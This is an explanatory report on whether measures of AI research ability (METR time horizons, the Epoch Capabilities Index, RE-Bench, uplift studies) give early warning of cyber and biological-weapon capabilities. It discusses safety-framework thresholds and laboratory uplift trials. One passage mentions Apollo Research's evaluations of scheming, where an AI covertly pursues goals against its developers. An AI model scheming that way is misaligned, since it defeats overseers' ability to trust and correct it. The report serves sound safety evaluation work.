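# How well measurements of AI research ability predict other dangerous capabilities

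## The measurements and the claim made for them

AI companies use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and repair the software that research depends on. Both the companies and outside evaluators now measure how well the systems do this work. These AI research measurements may be scores on test tasks, estimates of how much faster people work with AI, or figures from a company's own records.

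On its face, an AI research measurement shows how much of its research a company could hand over to machines. Some people also treat growing skill at AI research as an early sign that dangerous capabilities will soon grow, though they may be wrong. Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone build a biological weapon, or acting outside human control.

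### Safety frameworks and thresholds

Companies want early warning of dangerous capabilities because they have promised to act on it. They make these promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies where a developer names dangerous capabilities and commits to safeguards for each one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to require some of the practices by law.

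The core of a framework is the threshold, a capability level (or sometimes a pace of progress) at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Developers set thresholds in advance and then test new models against them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such thresholds already affect releases. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

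These policies also cover AI research in its own right. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose policies address AI that improves AI. According to METR's Ajeya Cotra in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a model reaches Anthropic's threshold when AI plausibly makes overall progress twice as fast as before. A company can therefore use an AI research measurement to tell whether a model is near the AI research threshold. It can also use the measurement as a warning about the cyber or biological thresholds, but evidence that the measurement works well for the first purpose is not evidence that it works for this one.

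The second job is part of a wider practice of looking for precursors, abilities that evaluators expect to appear before the dangerous one. A threshold is of little use to a developer who discovers it only after crossing it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, examined this reasoning in the frameworks of the time. The first versions from Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed a "safety buffer", a gap in difficulty between the precursor and the dangerous ability that leaves time to react. OpenAI's first version relied on such a buffer without saying so explicitly. Relying on a buffer means assuming that measurable precursors exist and that evaluators will detect them before the dangerous ability emerges. Barnett and Thiergart think both assumptions are poorly supported.

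A precursor evaluation usually tests a component of the dangerous skill or an easier version of it. AI research is an unusual precursor because designing a better training method is neither a component nor an easier version of making a pathogen. Anyone who offers skill at AI research as a warning of skill at making pathogens therefore has to explain what connects them.

### Three kinds of measurement

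Task scores come from giving an AI system a piece of machine-learning work and grading the result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a demanding recent example, InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI. In this test, an AI agent must invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and that the agent had never seen. The human technique trained a model on its own previous mistakes. The best attempts by recent models achieved 15% of that technique's performance gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

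Uplift studies measure how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. If a job takes a researcher nine hours alone and six hours with an AI agent, the uplift on that job is a factor of 1.5. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attempted to measure uplift for a whole company, which is much harder. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's team had deep access to Anthropic and concluded in a heavily redacted report of November 2026 that AI might be speeding up AI progress there by a factor of two.

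Internal productivity data are a company's records of its own work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, includes these figures.

These numbers come from the same few months. AI recovers a seventh of one human invention, does a quarter of a laboratory's work and perhaps doubles its pace. The results need not conflict, though they look hard to reconcile, because much of research is coding, debugging and running experiments, and a system can do a good deal of that while having few ideas worth publishing. But "AI is getting better at AI research" can therefore refer to quite different things, and a forecast based on one of them may fail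 when someone substitutes another.

*When AI Builds AI* reports the findings of an expert workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. It concludes that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for forecasting where automated AI research is going. The participants started from different assumptions about how AI research works, and the organisers warned that new data might not resolve those disagreements.

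### How METR estimates a time horizon

The most widely shared of these measurements is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human, which serves as a measure of difficulty. A two-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that an AI system can work alone for two hours.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt each task, times them, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a rise in the time horizon may already include a rise in cyber skill, which complicates using it to predict cyber skill. In March 2026 the suite held about 230 tasks in about 80 families,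 according to METR (2026). Each model typically attempted each task eight times, and METR scored each attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR then fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and H is the model's 50% time horizon, the fitted chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls away as tasks get longer. When t equals H the fraction is one half, which is what makes H the 50% horizon. Take a model with a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1. The curve gives it an 80% chance on half-hour tasks and a 20% chance on eight-hour ones. Since H and β fix the whole curve, the 80% horizon that METR also publishes is not a fully independent finding.

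Actual results are less smooth than the curve. METR put the horizon of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon has two limitations as an alarm. First, equal multiples of the horizon can represent unequal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Second, doubling the horizon does not double the share of research that AI can do, as METR (2026) pointed out in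 a note on the measure's limitations, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways when it does fail. Converting a horizon into a research speed-up also requires data on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves.

By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. The November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reported. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of the designs useful.

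### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A time horizon comes from one family of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to measure general capability on a single scale by combining many benchmarks. Few models have been tested on the same benchmarks, which makes their scores hard to combine. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

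Overlaps make up for the gaps. If model A and model B have no test in common, but model C has taken tests with each of them, C's results show how the tests compare in difficulty, and so how A compares with B. Ho and colleagues do this for the whole table together, with one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit more capable should score about 73% if the slope is 1 and about 95% if the slope is 3. The fitting procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores come closest to those in the table. It doesn't use release dates or computing power.

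The resulting scores have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets the published scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI says the index now uses 41 benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues state that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do. Anthropic's models, for example, did better than expected from their general score on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate scales for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. The cyber scale includes many tests that the general index leaves out, so a model could in principle become much better at cyber tasks while its general score hardly changed.

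### Two routes from AI research to other dangers

One possible reason that skill at AI research might be related to skill at hacking or biology is that they draw on the same abilities. Following a long chain of reasoning, noticing one's own mistakes and using software tools are useful both for tuning a neural network and for finding a security flaw in a company's network. If so, training that improves these abilities improves performance at everything that depends on them, and a higher AI research score is one sign of that general improvement.

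AI that is good at AI research speeds up the work of AI companies, so later models arrive sooner, and those models are better at every skill, including dangerous ones. GovAI's paper explains why the effect could be large. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI systems, but a company can run many copies of an AI researcher at once, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Each improved model would then enlarge that workforce again.

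People often run the two routes together, but they lead to different forecasts.

If the prediction rests on shared ability, it applies to the model being tested, at the time of the test. A model with a high AI research score should also be good at cyber tasks, whether or not anybody uses it for research. The score can give advance warning only if the AI research test is easier than the dangerous task, so that models pass the test some months before they can do the task. In that case, any general test of the right difficulty ought to work equally well. Barnett and Thiergart describe a bad version of the shared-ability case, in which a third factor produces the precursor and the dangerous capability together, so nobody gets any warning.

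On the causal route, AI research ability should change the rate of progress, so the forecast concerns later models. In data to late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 of their units a year. Suppose a dangerous ability lies 1.1 units beyond today's best model. At the usual pace, it arrives in two years. If AI doubles the pace of research, it arrives in one, and a developer that planned its safeguards on the old schedule is a year late. The forecast therefore depends on how much AI is actually speeding up research, and even a very capable AI researcher has no effect on that if its developer doesn't use it.

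AI research ability could speed up AI progress without predicting a model's other skills, or the reverse. A company might train a model that is excellent at machine learning but ignorant of biology. Its AI research score would then be a poor guide to its own biological skill, but the model could still speed up the development of a successor that knew a lot of biology. Research might also depend more on scarce computing power than on labour. In that case, AI research scores would keep rising alongside cyber scores, but progress would not speed up.

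Relying on the causal route has a drawback, because the more AI speeds up research, the less time there is between the warning and the danger.

### Three views of what to watch

Some people argue that measurements of AI research ability give the earliest warning of other dangerous capabilities because AI research helps produce those capabilities. The *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI, sets out the premise. AISI argues that automating AI research could hasten the arrival of the capabilities needed for cyberattack or biological misuse, and that the speed-up could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and develop safeguards. People who hold this view conclude that AI research itself should be monitored, because a cyber test detects an ability once a model has it, whereas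 a measurement of research speed concerns the process that will produce the next several models. GovAI's paper recommends a policy along these lines, which would require companies to report how far they have automated their research and how fast their AI is progressing.

The claim that AI research ability predicts other dangerous capabilities is sometimes confused with a narrower one about AI research alone. Charles Foster of METR told the news site Transformer, in *When AI starts writing itself*, that a benchmark of self-contained, easily checked tasks "is an early warning sign", because those tasks differ so much from real AI research. He was referring to the automation of AI research, and whether the warning extends to weapons or hacking is a separate question.

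A second camp would say that a general capability index predicts other dangerous capabilities as well as an AI research score does. Their support comes mostly from forecasting practice. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods, some of which first predict a general score and then use it to predict results on particular benchmarks. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that took part in the work, shows forecasts made this way from the same general rating for both Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and RE-Bench, a test of AI research. If the general rating predicts hacking skill well enough, an AI research score adds little.

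Ho and colleagues report a result that supports the same view. They fitted a line predicting the logarithm of METR's time horizon from a general capability score, using about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. The general score accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (an R² of 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data to compare. Much of the information in the time horizon was therefore already in the general score. However, this support is weaker than it looks, because the models span several years in which nearly every score rose, and two measures that rise over the same period will correlate even if they rise for different reasons.

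The disagreement between these camps depends on whether AI is already changing the pace of research. If it is not, the general index probably already captures most of the information in a task score. If it is, an uplift study or a company's internal data might reveal the change while the index still looks normal. Ho and colleagues think their method can detect a rapid acceleration, but it relies on the scores of finished models, so it can detect the acceleration only after those scores reflect it.

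Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) recommends that evaluators "directly measure the capability of interest, if possible", instead of relying on a proxy. Apollo's precursor evaluations for scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users, had been unreliable predictors of its later scheming tests. Apollo accepts that a direct test cannot always be built yet. Direct tests also detect a danger late, because a model that passes one already has the ability. Barnett and Thiergart observe that evaluations can show "the latest point at which action must be taken", which does not guarantee a comfortable margin. How much this matters depends on how long the safeguards take to build, and a company that could tighten its safeguards in a week would have little need of a proxy.

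### Judging a warning

Predictive validity is the degree to which a measurement forecasts a separate outcome observed later. Some evidence that people commonly offer doesn't meet this definition. A cyber score that forms part of an AI research suite is not a separate outcome, and a strong correlation between AI research scores and cyber scores from the same month is not direct evidence about later outcomes.

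A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the thing it is meant to warn of. A measurement can be excellent in other respects without doing this. For example, if every model's AI research score exactly equalled its hacking score, anyone could work out one from the other, but the research score would give no advance warning because both would reach the danger level on the same day.

An alarm level set on an AI research measurement can fail in two ways. It can miss a danger, as when a model reaches the cyber threshold while its AI research scores are still below the alarm level. It can also raise a false alarm, so that the developer brings in expensive safeguards or delays a release and the expected ability does not appear. Lowering the alarm level will generally reduce misses and increase false alarms. Apollo regards misses as more serious, which is reasonable when the danger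 is a weapon, although people may well ignore an alarm after several false ones.

A false alarm is also hard to recognise at the time, because it looks exactly like a very early warning of a danger that has not yet arrived. Only a deadline set in advance can distinguish the two.

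## Stating the prediction and choosing the outcome

A forecaster must fix the measurement, the outcome, the size of the change and the deadline before anyone can test the claim that AI research scores are a leading indicator of dangerous capabilities. Otherwise, a defender of the claim can explain away almost any result. If METR's time horizon doubles and cyber scores stay flat, for example, the defender can reply that cyber skill will follow next year, that the horizon needed to triple, that the claim was about biology, or that a company's internal data would have been a better signal.

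Leaving these choices open also makes it easier to mistake a lucky prediction for a good one. Three measurements, four outcomes and four lead times make 48 possible predictions. If all 48 are worthless and each has a 5% chance of looking right by accident, an analyst who tries every one should expect two or three to look right. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that even a controlled trial of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is difficult to interpret unless the researchers specify the threshold in advance.

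### A claim that can fail

A testable prediction has a simple form. If the measurement M reaches an alarm level m at time t, the outcome Y will grow at least k-fold within the lead time L:

if M(t) ≥ m, then Y(t + L) ≥ k × Y(t)

A forecaster could predict that whenever METR's time horizon for the best released model doubles within three months, the length of cyber task that the best model completes half the time will at least double in the next eight months. This prediction is fully specified but nearly useless as a test of METR's measure. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, estimates that this cyber task length doubles about every eight months or faster. If that trend continues, the prediction will come true whatever happens to METR's time horizon.

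If the outcome doubles every d months, the existing trend already gives growth by a factor of 2^(L/d) in L months, so k has to be larger than that. Here the factor is 2. Setting k at 3 predicts growth faster than the trend, because the cyber time horizon would have to double about every five months. The prediction is then that when the best released model's time horizon doubles within three months, the best model's cyber time horizon will at least triple in the following eight. If the cyber time horizon doesn't triple by the deadline after such a doubling, the prediction is a false alarm. A tripling that no such doubling preceded counts as a miss.

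The change should also be large enough to matter to a developer deciding on safeguards. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) measure the change in experiments with human volunteers by dividing people's performance with AI by their performance without it. They advise researchers to plan each study around the smallest ratio that would raise a safety concern, and give 5 as an example.

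### Four tests, in order

A prediction in this form has to pass four tests.

1. The measurement and the outcome move together.
2. The measurement moves first, and by long enough to be useful.
3. The measurement improves on a forecast made from a general capability index, or simply from the release date. This is its incremental validity.
4. At the chosen alarm level, misses and false alarms are rare enough for a developer to act on the alarm.

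Running the tests in this order saves work. There is little point in testing whether a measurement leads the outcome if the two are unrelated. A measurement that leads the outcome but adds nothing to the ECI takes more effort to obtain than the ECI and gives no new information. A measurement can pass the first three tests and still fail as an alarm, because a real but weak relationship produces too many errors.

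The two routes from AI research to other dangers require different data. For the shared-ability route, researchers can compare dozens of models and check whether those with high AI research scores also have high cyber scores. The incremental validity test is the hardest to pass here, because a general index is an attempt to measure the same shared ability. If AI research scores failed this test, the shared ability could still be real, but the general index, which costs less to run, would measure it just as well.

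The causal route predicts that when AI speeds up a company's research in one period, the dangerous capabilities of its models grow faster in the next. Comparing periods is the most important test of this prediction, because a table of models from a single month provides almost no evidence about timing. The rival forecast extrapolates the general index's recent trend. There are far fewer periods than models to compare, so even if the causal route is real, it may take years to collect enough data to confirm it. That delay is a problem if dangerous capabilities are growing faster in the meantime.

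### From knowledge tests to observed misuse

The possible outcomes differ in how close they come to actual harm, and the closer ones have less data.

Knowledge tests are the weakest choice of outcome, because answering a question about an experiment is much easier than deciding what to do in one. However, evaluators can run them cheaply on nearly every model. UK AISI has a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with relevant PhDs or similar experience scored 38%. Models first passed that score in 2024, and by 2025 they scored up to 60% above it.

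Task suites require the model to do something, so they can reveal weaknesses that a knowledge test would miss. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the real records of 20 decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

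Human uplift trials compare what people achieve with AI against what a control group achieves. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers can work up to such trials. Developers first compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of older models, then test abilities that experts consider bottlenecks, and finally have novices simulate part of an attack. The trials take months, and newer models are out by the time they finish. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, with new trials run only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. An AI research score could go into that regression beside the other benchmarks, and its coefficient would estimate what it adds, but a handful of trials is too few to estimate many coefficients.

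Observed misuse is the strongest outcome because it is the harm itself, but it is hard to interpret. If a developer acts on a warning and its safeguards prevent an attack, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. The number of observed attacks also depends on how many people want to attack, how well their targets defend themselves, and whether anyone notices that AI was involved.

Researchers have tried to use expert judgment to link AI capability to harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and the damage they do. For one kind of attack, nine security experts estimated how these quantities would change as AI scores rose on two hacking benchmarks. Their estimates varied more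 as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they disagreed most about the most capable AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In a similar exercise in biology, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. A change in one outcome, such as a trial result, can therefore mean a much smaller change in another, such as the risk of an outbreak.

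### How evaluators build the cyber measures

For now, most tests of the claim will have to use task suites, and cyber has some of the best developed ones.

UK AISI builds its cyber time horizon with METR's method, except that it uses experts' estimates of how long each task would take instead of timing people. If the experts overestimate every task by the same factor, the horizon is too long but its doubling time is right. If they overestimate long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, the horizon will seem to grow faster than it does.

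These tasks are also separate, while a real attack links them together. AISI also tests models on a cyber range, a network of computers that mimics a target, which they must work through in stages. In its 2025 results, models were getting better at the easiest of the first three stages but seldom completed the other two. By then, AISI had already seen a model complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of human experience. A forecaster who chose expert-level tasks as the outcome would therefore have dated the danger earlier than one who chose the cyber range.

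Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the Cyber-ECI combines many benchmarks into one cyber scale. The general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI adds 34 and fits all the benchmarks together. It then holds each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed, estimates each model's capability again from its cyber scores alone, and puts the results on the general index's scale. A model with a Cyber-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on cyber tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

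Rescaling makes the Cyber-ECI rise at the same overall pace as the general scale, so comparing the two cannot show whether cyber skill has kept pace with general capability. The Cyber-ECI can still reveal a sudden jump by one model, or a developer whose models become unusually good at cyber tasks. The difficulty ratings also depend partly on performance outside cyber, because they come from a fit that used coding and mathematics scores to help estimate each model's capability.

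### The same models on paper and in the laboratory

Biology shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that on one such test the leading model scored 43.8% and the virologists scored 22.1%.

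AI also made novices much better at written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chan and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of tasks that people can do at a computer. In one of the tasks, the researchers gave the novices the key published paper, which probably narrowed the gap. UK AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one.

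The laboratory results look quite different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by the research group Active Site. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring out small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The AI group could use three companies' best models, including o3, with the safety classifiers off.

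The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the group without AI (6.6%) did so. AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

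Whether this counts as a negative result depends on the size of change someone had in mind. A fivefold uplift, the example Vaccaro and colleagues give, is well outside the plausible range, but a doubling is not. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

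Suppose someone had raised an alarm in early 2025 because AI research scores were climbing. Judged by the virology questions, the alarm was right and, if anything, late, but judged by the laboratory trial it was false, at least for that summer. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study, and 4.16 and 1.4 do not measure the same thing. We can still judge the alarm against each outcome separately, without comparing the two figures.

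The finding that LLMs didn't uplift novices in the lab may not last. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in November 2026. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials for assembling DNA and only 12 had succeeded, so the problem seemed to be poor hands-on skill. The notebooks showed that many had used the wrong pieces of DNA, and that only 29 had used both the right pieces and a method that could work. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice what it had seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that some of the problems came from the models' bad advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

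This fits with *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, which argues that inexperience in the laboratory is weak protection because the simplest path to misuse needs only basic skills. It also means that an alarm from early 2025 could count as false if the lead time is set at six months but correct if it is set at two years.

Two outcome measures can give different results even within one study. In the Amazon trial by Gupta and colleagues, non-experts planned simulated attacks under three arrangements: with a search engine, with an AI model from the start, or first without the model and then with it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group each came from. They rated some plans made with the model as equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift over public tools only for radiological weapons. A developer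 whose threshold was expert-level instructions would therefore have read the trial quite differently from one whose threshold was uplift.

### When the measurement and the outcome overlap

An AI research measurement can seem to predict an outcome because the two partly consist of the same thing. The simplest case is shared tasks. Suppose two suites of 20 tasks have five in common, scores vary equally on every task, and a model's score on one task doesn't help predict its score on any other. The two suites' average scores will still have a correlation of 5/20, or 0.25. With ten tasks in common, the correlation is 0.5, which corresponds to an R² of 0.25. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an R² above 0.25 on new data as a mark of a strong stand-in task, so two suites could reach that threshold through shared tasks alone. Where tasks overlap, as they may between METR's suite and a cyber suite, the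 remedy is to remove the shared tasks from one suite and recalculate the correlation.

Shared skills are harder to remove. Coding helps with AI research, hacking and, increasingly, tests of biology. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared models with PhD biologists who also had two years of coding experience. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run specialised biology software and found that failures often came from mishandled data or trouble working autonomously. A model that became a better programmer could do better on such tests without learning any biology.

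This isn't a flaw if a real attacker would also need to write code. The two scores should then correlate because both depend on coding, as the shared-ability route predicts. The correlation is misleading when the outcome involves code only because evaluators find it convenient to test models on computers. An outcome that involves no coding, such as novices' success at growing cells, can help distinguish the two cases.

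Overlap can also enter when developers choose their benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends comparing new models with old ones on tests that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, so that developers can draw conclusions about high-risk areas without testing everything there. This is sensible for screening. But if AI research scores also follow general capability, they will correlate with any benchmark chosen this way, and the correlation will reflect the choice of benchmark as much as the dangerous capability.

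The outcomes with the most data tend to be the ones that overlap most with the measurement of AI research ability. Cyber suites cover many models, but they rely heavily on coding, which AI research also requires. Laboratory bench work shares very little with training a neural network, so it is a much clearer test of whether the measurement predicts a different capability, but each trial takes months and covers only a few models.

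## Checking what machine-learning task scores measure

On the causal route, a high score on machine-learning tasks is a warning because a model that earns one should speed up research. This holds only if the score reflects abilities that real research needs. It may not, because people who design task suites tend to choose work that a computer can grade, and researchers also have to do things that are hard to grade, such as choosing a question or deciding that a project has failed.

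### RE-Bench and the time budget

METR published RE-Bench, an early and influential suite of this kind, in November 2024. It has seven machine-learning engineering problems. In each, the participant gets a computer with powerful chips, a starting solution that works poorly, and a score to improve. One problem is to make a training script run faster without changing what it produces. Another is to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a training run too large to try.

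The measures differ from problem to problem, so METR put them on a common scale. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. A participant who closes half the gap between them scores 0.5, and one who beats the reference solution scores more than 1.

For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above zero in 82% and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were a total across multiple attempts, and only the best attempt counted, so an agent could make dozens of short ones.

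The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which helps most when time is short, but people gained more from extra hours. Someone reading these results in late 2024 could have concluded that AI was far ahead of experts or far behind them, depending on the time budget. AI compared worst at the longest budget, which was the most relevant one because real projects take weeks or months.

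Two other suites fill gaps in RE-Bench. MLE-bench uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build accurate models, so it covers many more problems and can rank an agent against human competitors on the contest leaderboards. PaperBench asks agents to replicate 20 published machine-learning papers from scratch, which is a longer and messier job than improving one number. But the agent still starts with a question already known to be worth asking and roughly what the answer is. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that automatic grading makes tests objective, repeatable and cheap, but limits them to work whose success the designers can define in advance.

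### Saturation

By 2026, AI agents were beating skilled people at several tasks of this sort. Anthropic asks its new models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that METR's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes in 2024 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

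A suite that reports the percentage of tasks solved has a ceiling, whereas a speed-up can keep growing. When models get close to that ceiling, the suite is saturated, meaning that further gains in ability hardly change the score.

The S-shaped curve behind the ECI shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a suite has a slope of 1, and a model's successor is 1.1 units more capable. That is about two years of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured. How far the score rises depends on where the older model started:

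| Older model's capability, relative to the suite's difficulty | Older model's score | Successor's score | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 units below | 0.6% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| Equal | 50.0% | 75.0% | 25.0 |
| 4 units above | 98.2% | 99.4% | 1.2 |

The gain in ability is the same in every row. In the last row, two years of progress move the score by about one point, and chance alone can easily move it that much on a suite of 100 tasks. A suite that is much too hard has the same problem, as the first row shows.

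A saturated suite is useless as a leading indicator because its score stays flat whether progress is speeding up or has stopped. And if cyber scores climb while a saturated AI research score stays at 98%, the two abilities will look unrelated even if they are improving together.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an unreleased system called Model 2. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer captured increases in capability. Anthropic was therefore less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in the assessments in its earlier reports.

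Developers and evaluators have had to use other evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, and found that most of the tests of autonomy were saturated. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mostly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task called Sunlight.

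METR (2026) did not consider any of its time-horizon figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a model is dangerous, but the conclusion can't add much to a forecast of other capabilities if that forecast already uses the same benchmarks and trend.

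Anthropic still had at least one test that could show improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, compares Model 2 with Mythos 5 on two measures. On the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead, or roughly a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3%. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it a full set of general skills. If so, a measure of AI research ability showed a change that barely appeared in the general index. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the index figure had wide error bars. The researcher test may be noisy too, since the older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% on it, more than Mythos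 5.

### Inventing a training method

Saturated scores would be less worrying if the models that achieve them could also do research. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests research ability more directly, because the agent has to come up with an idea, implement it, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

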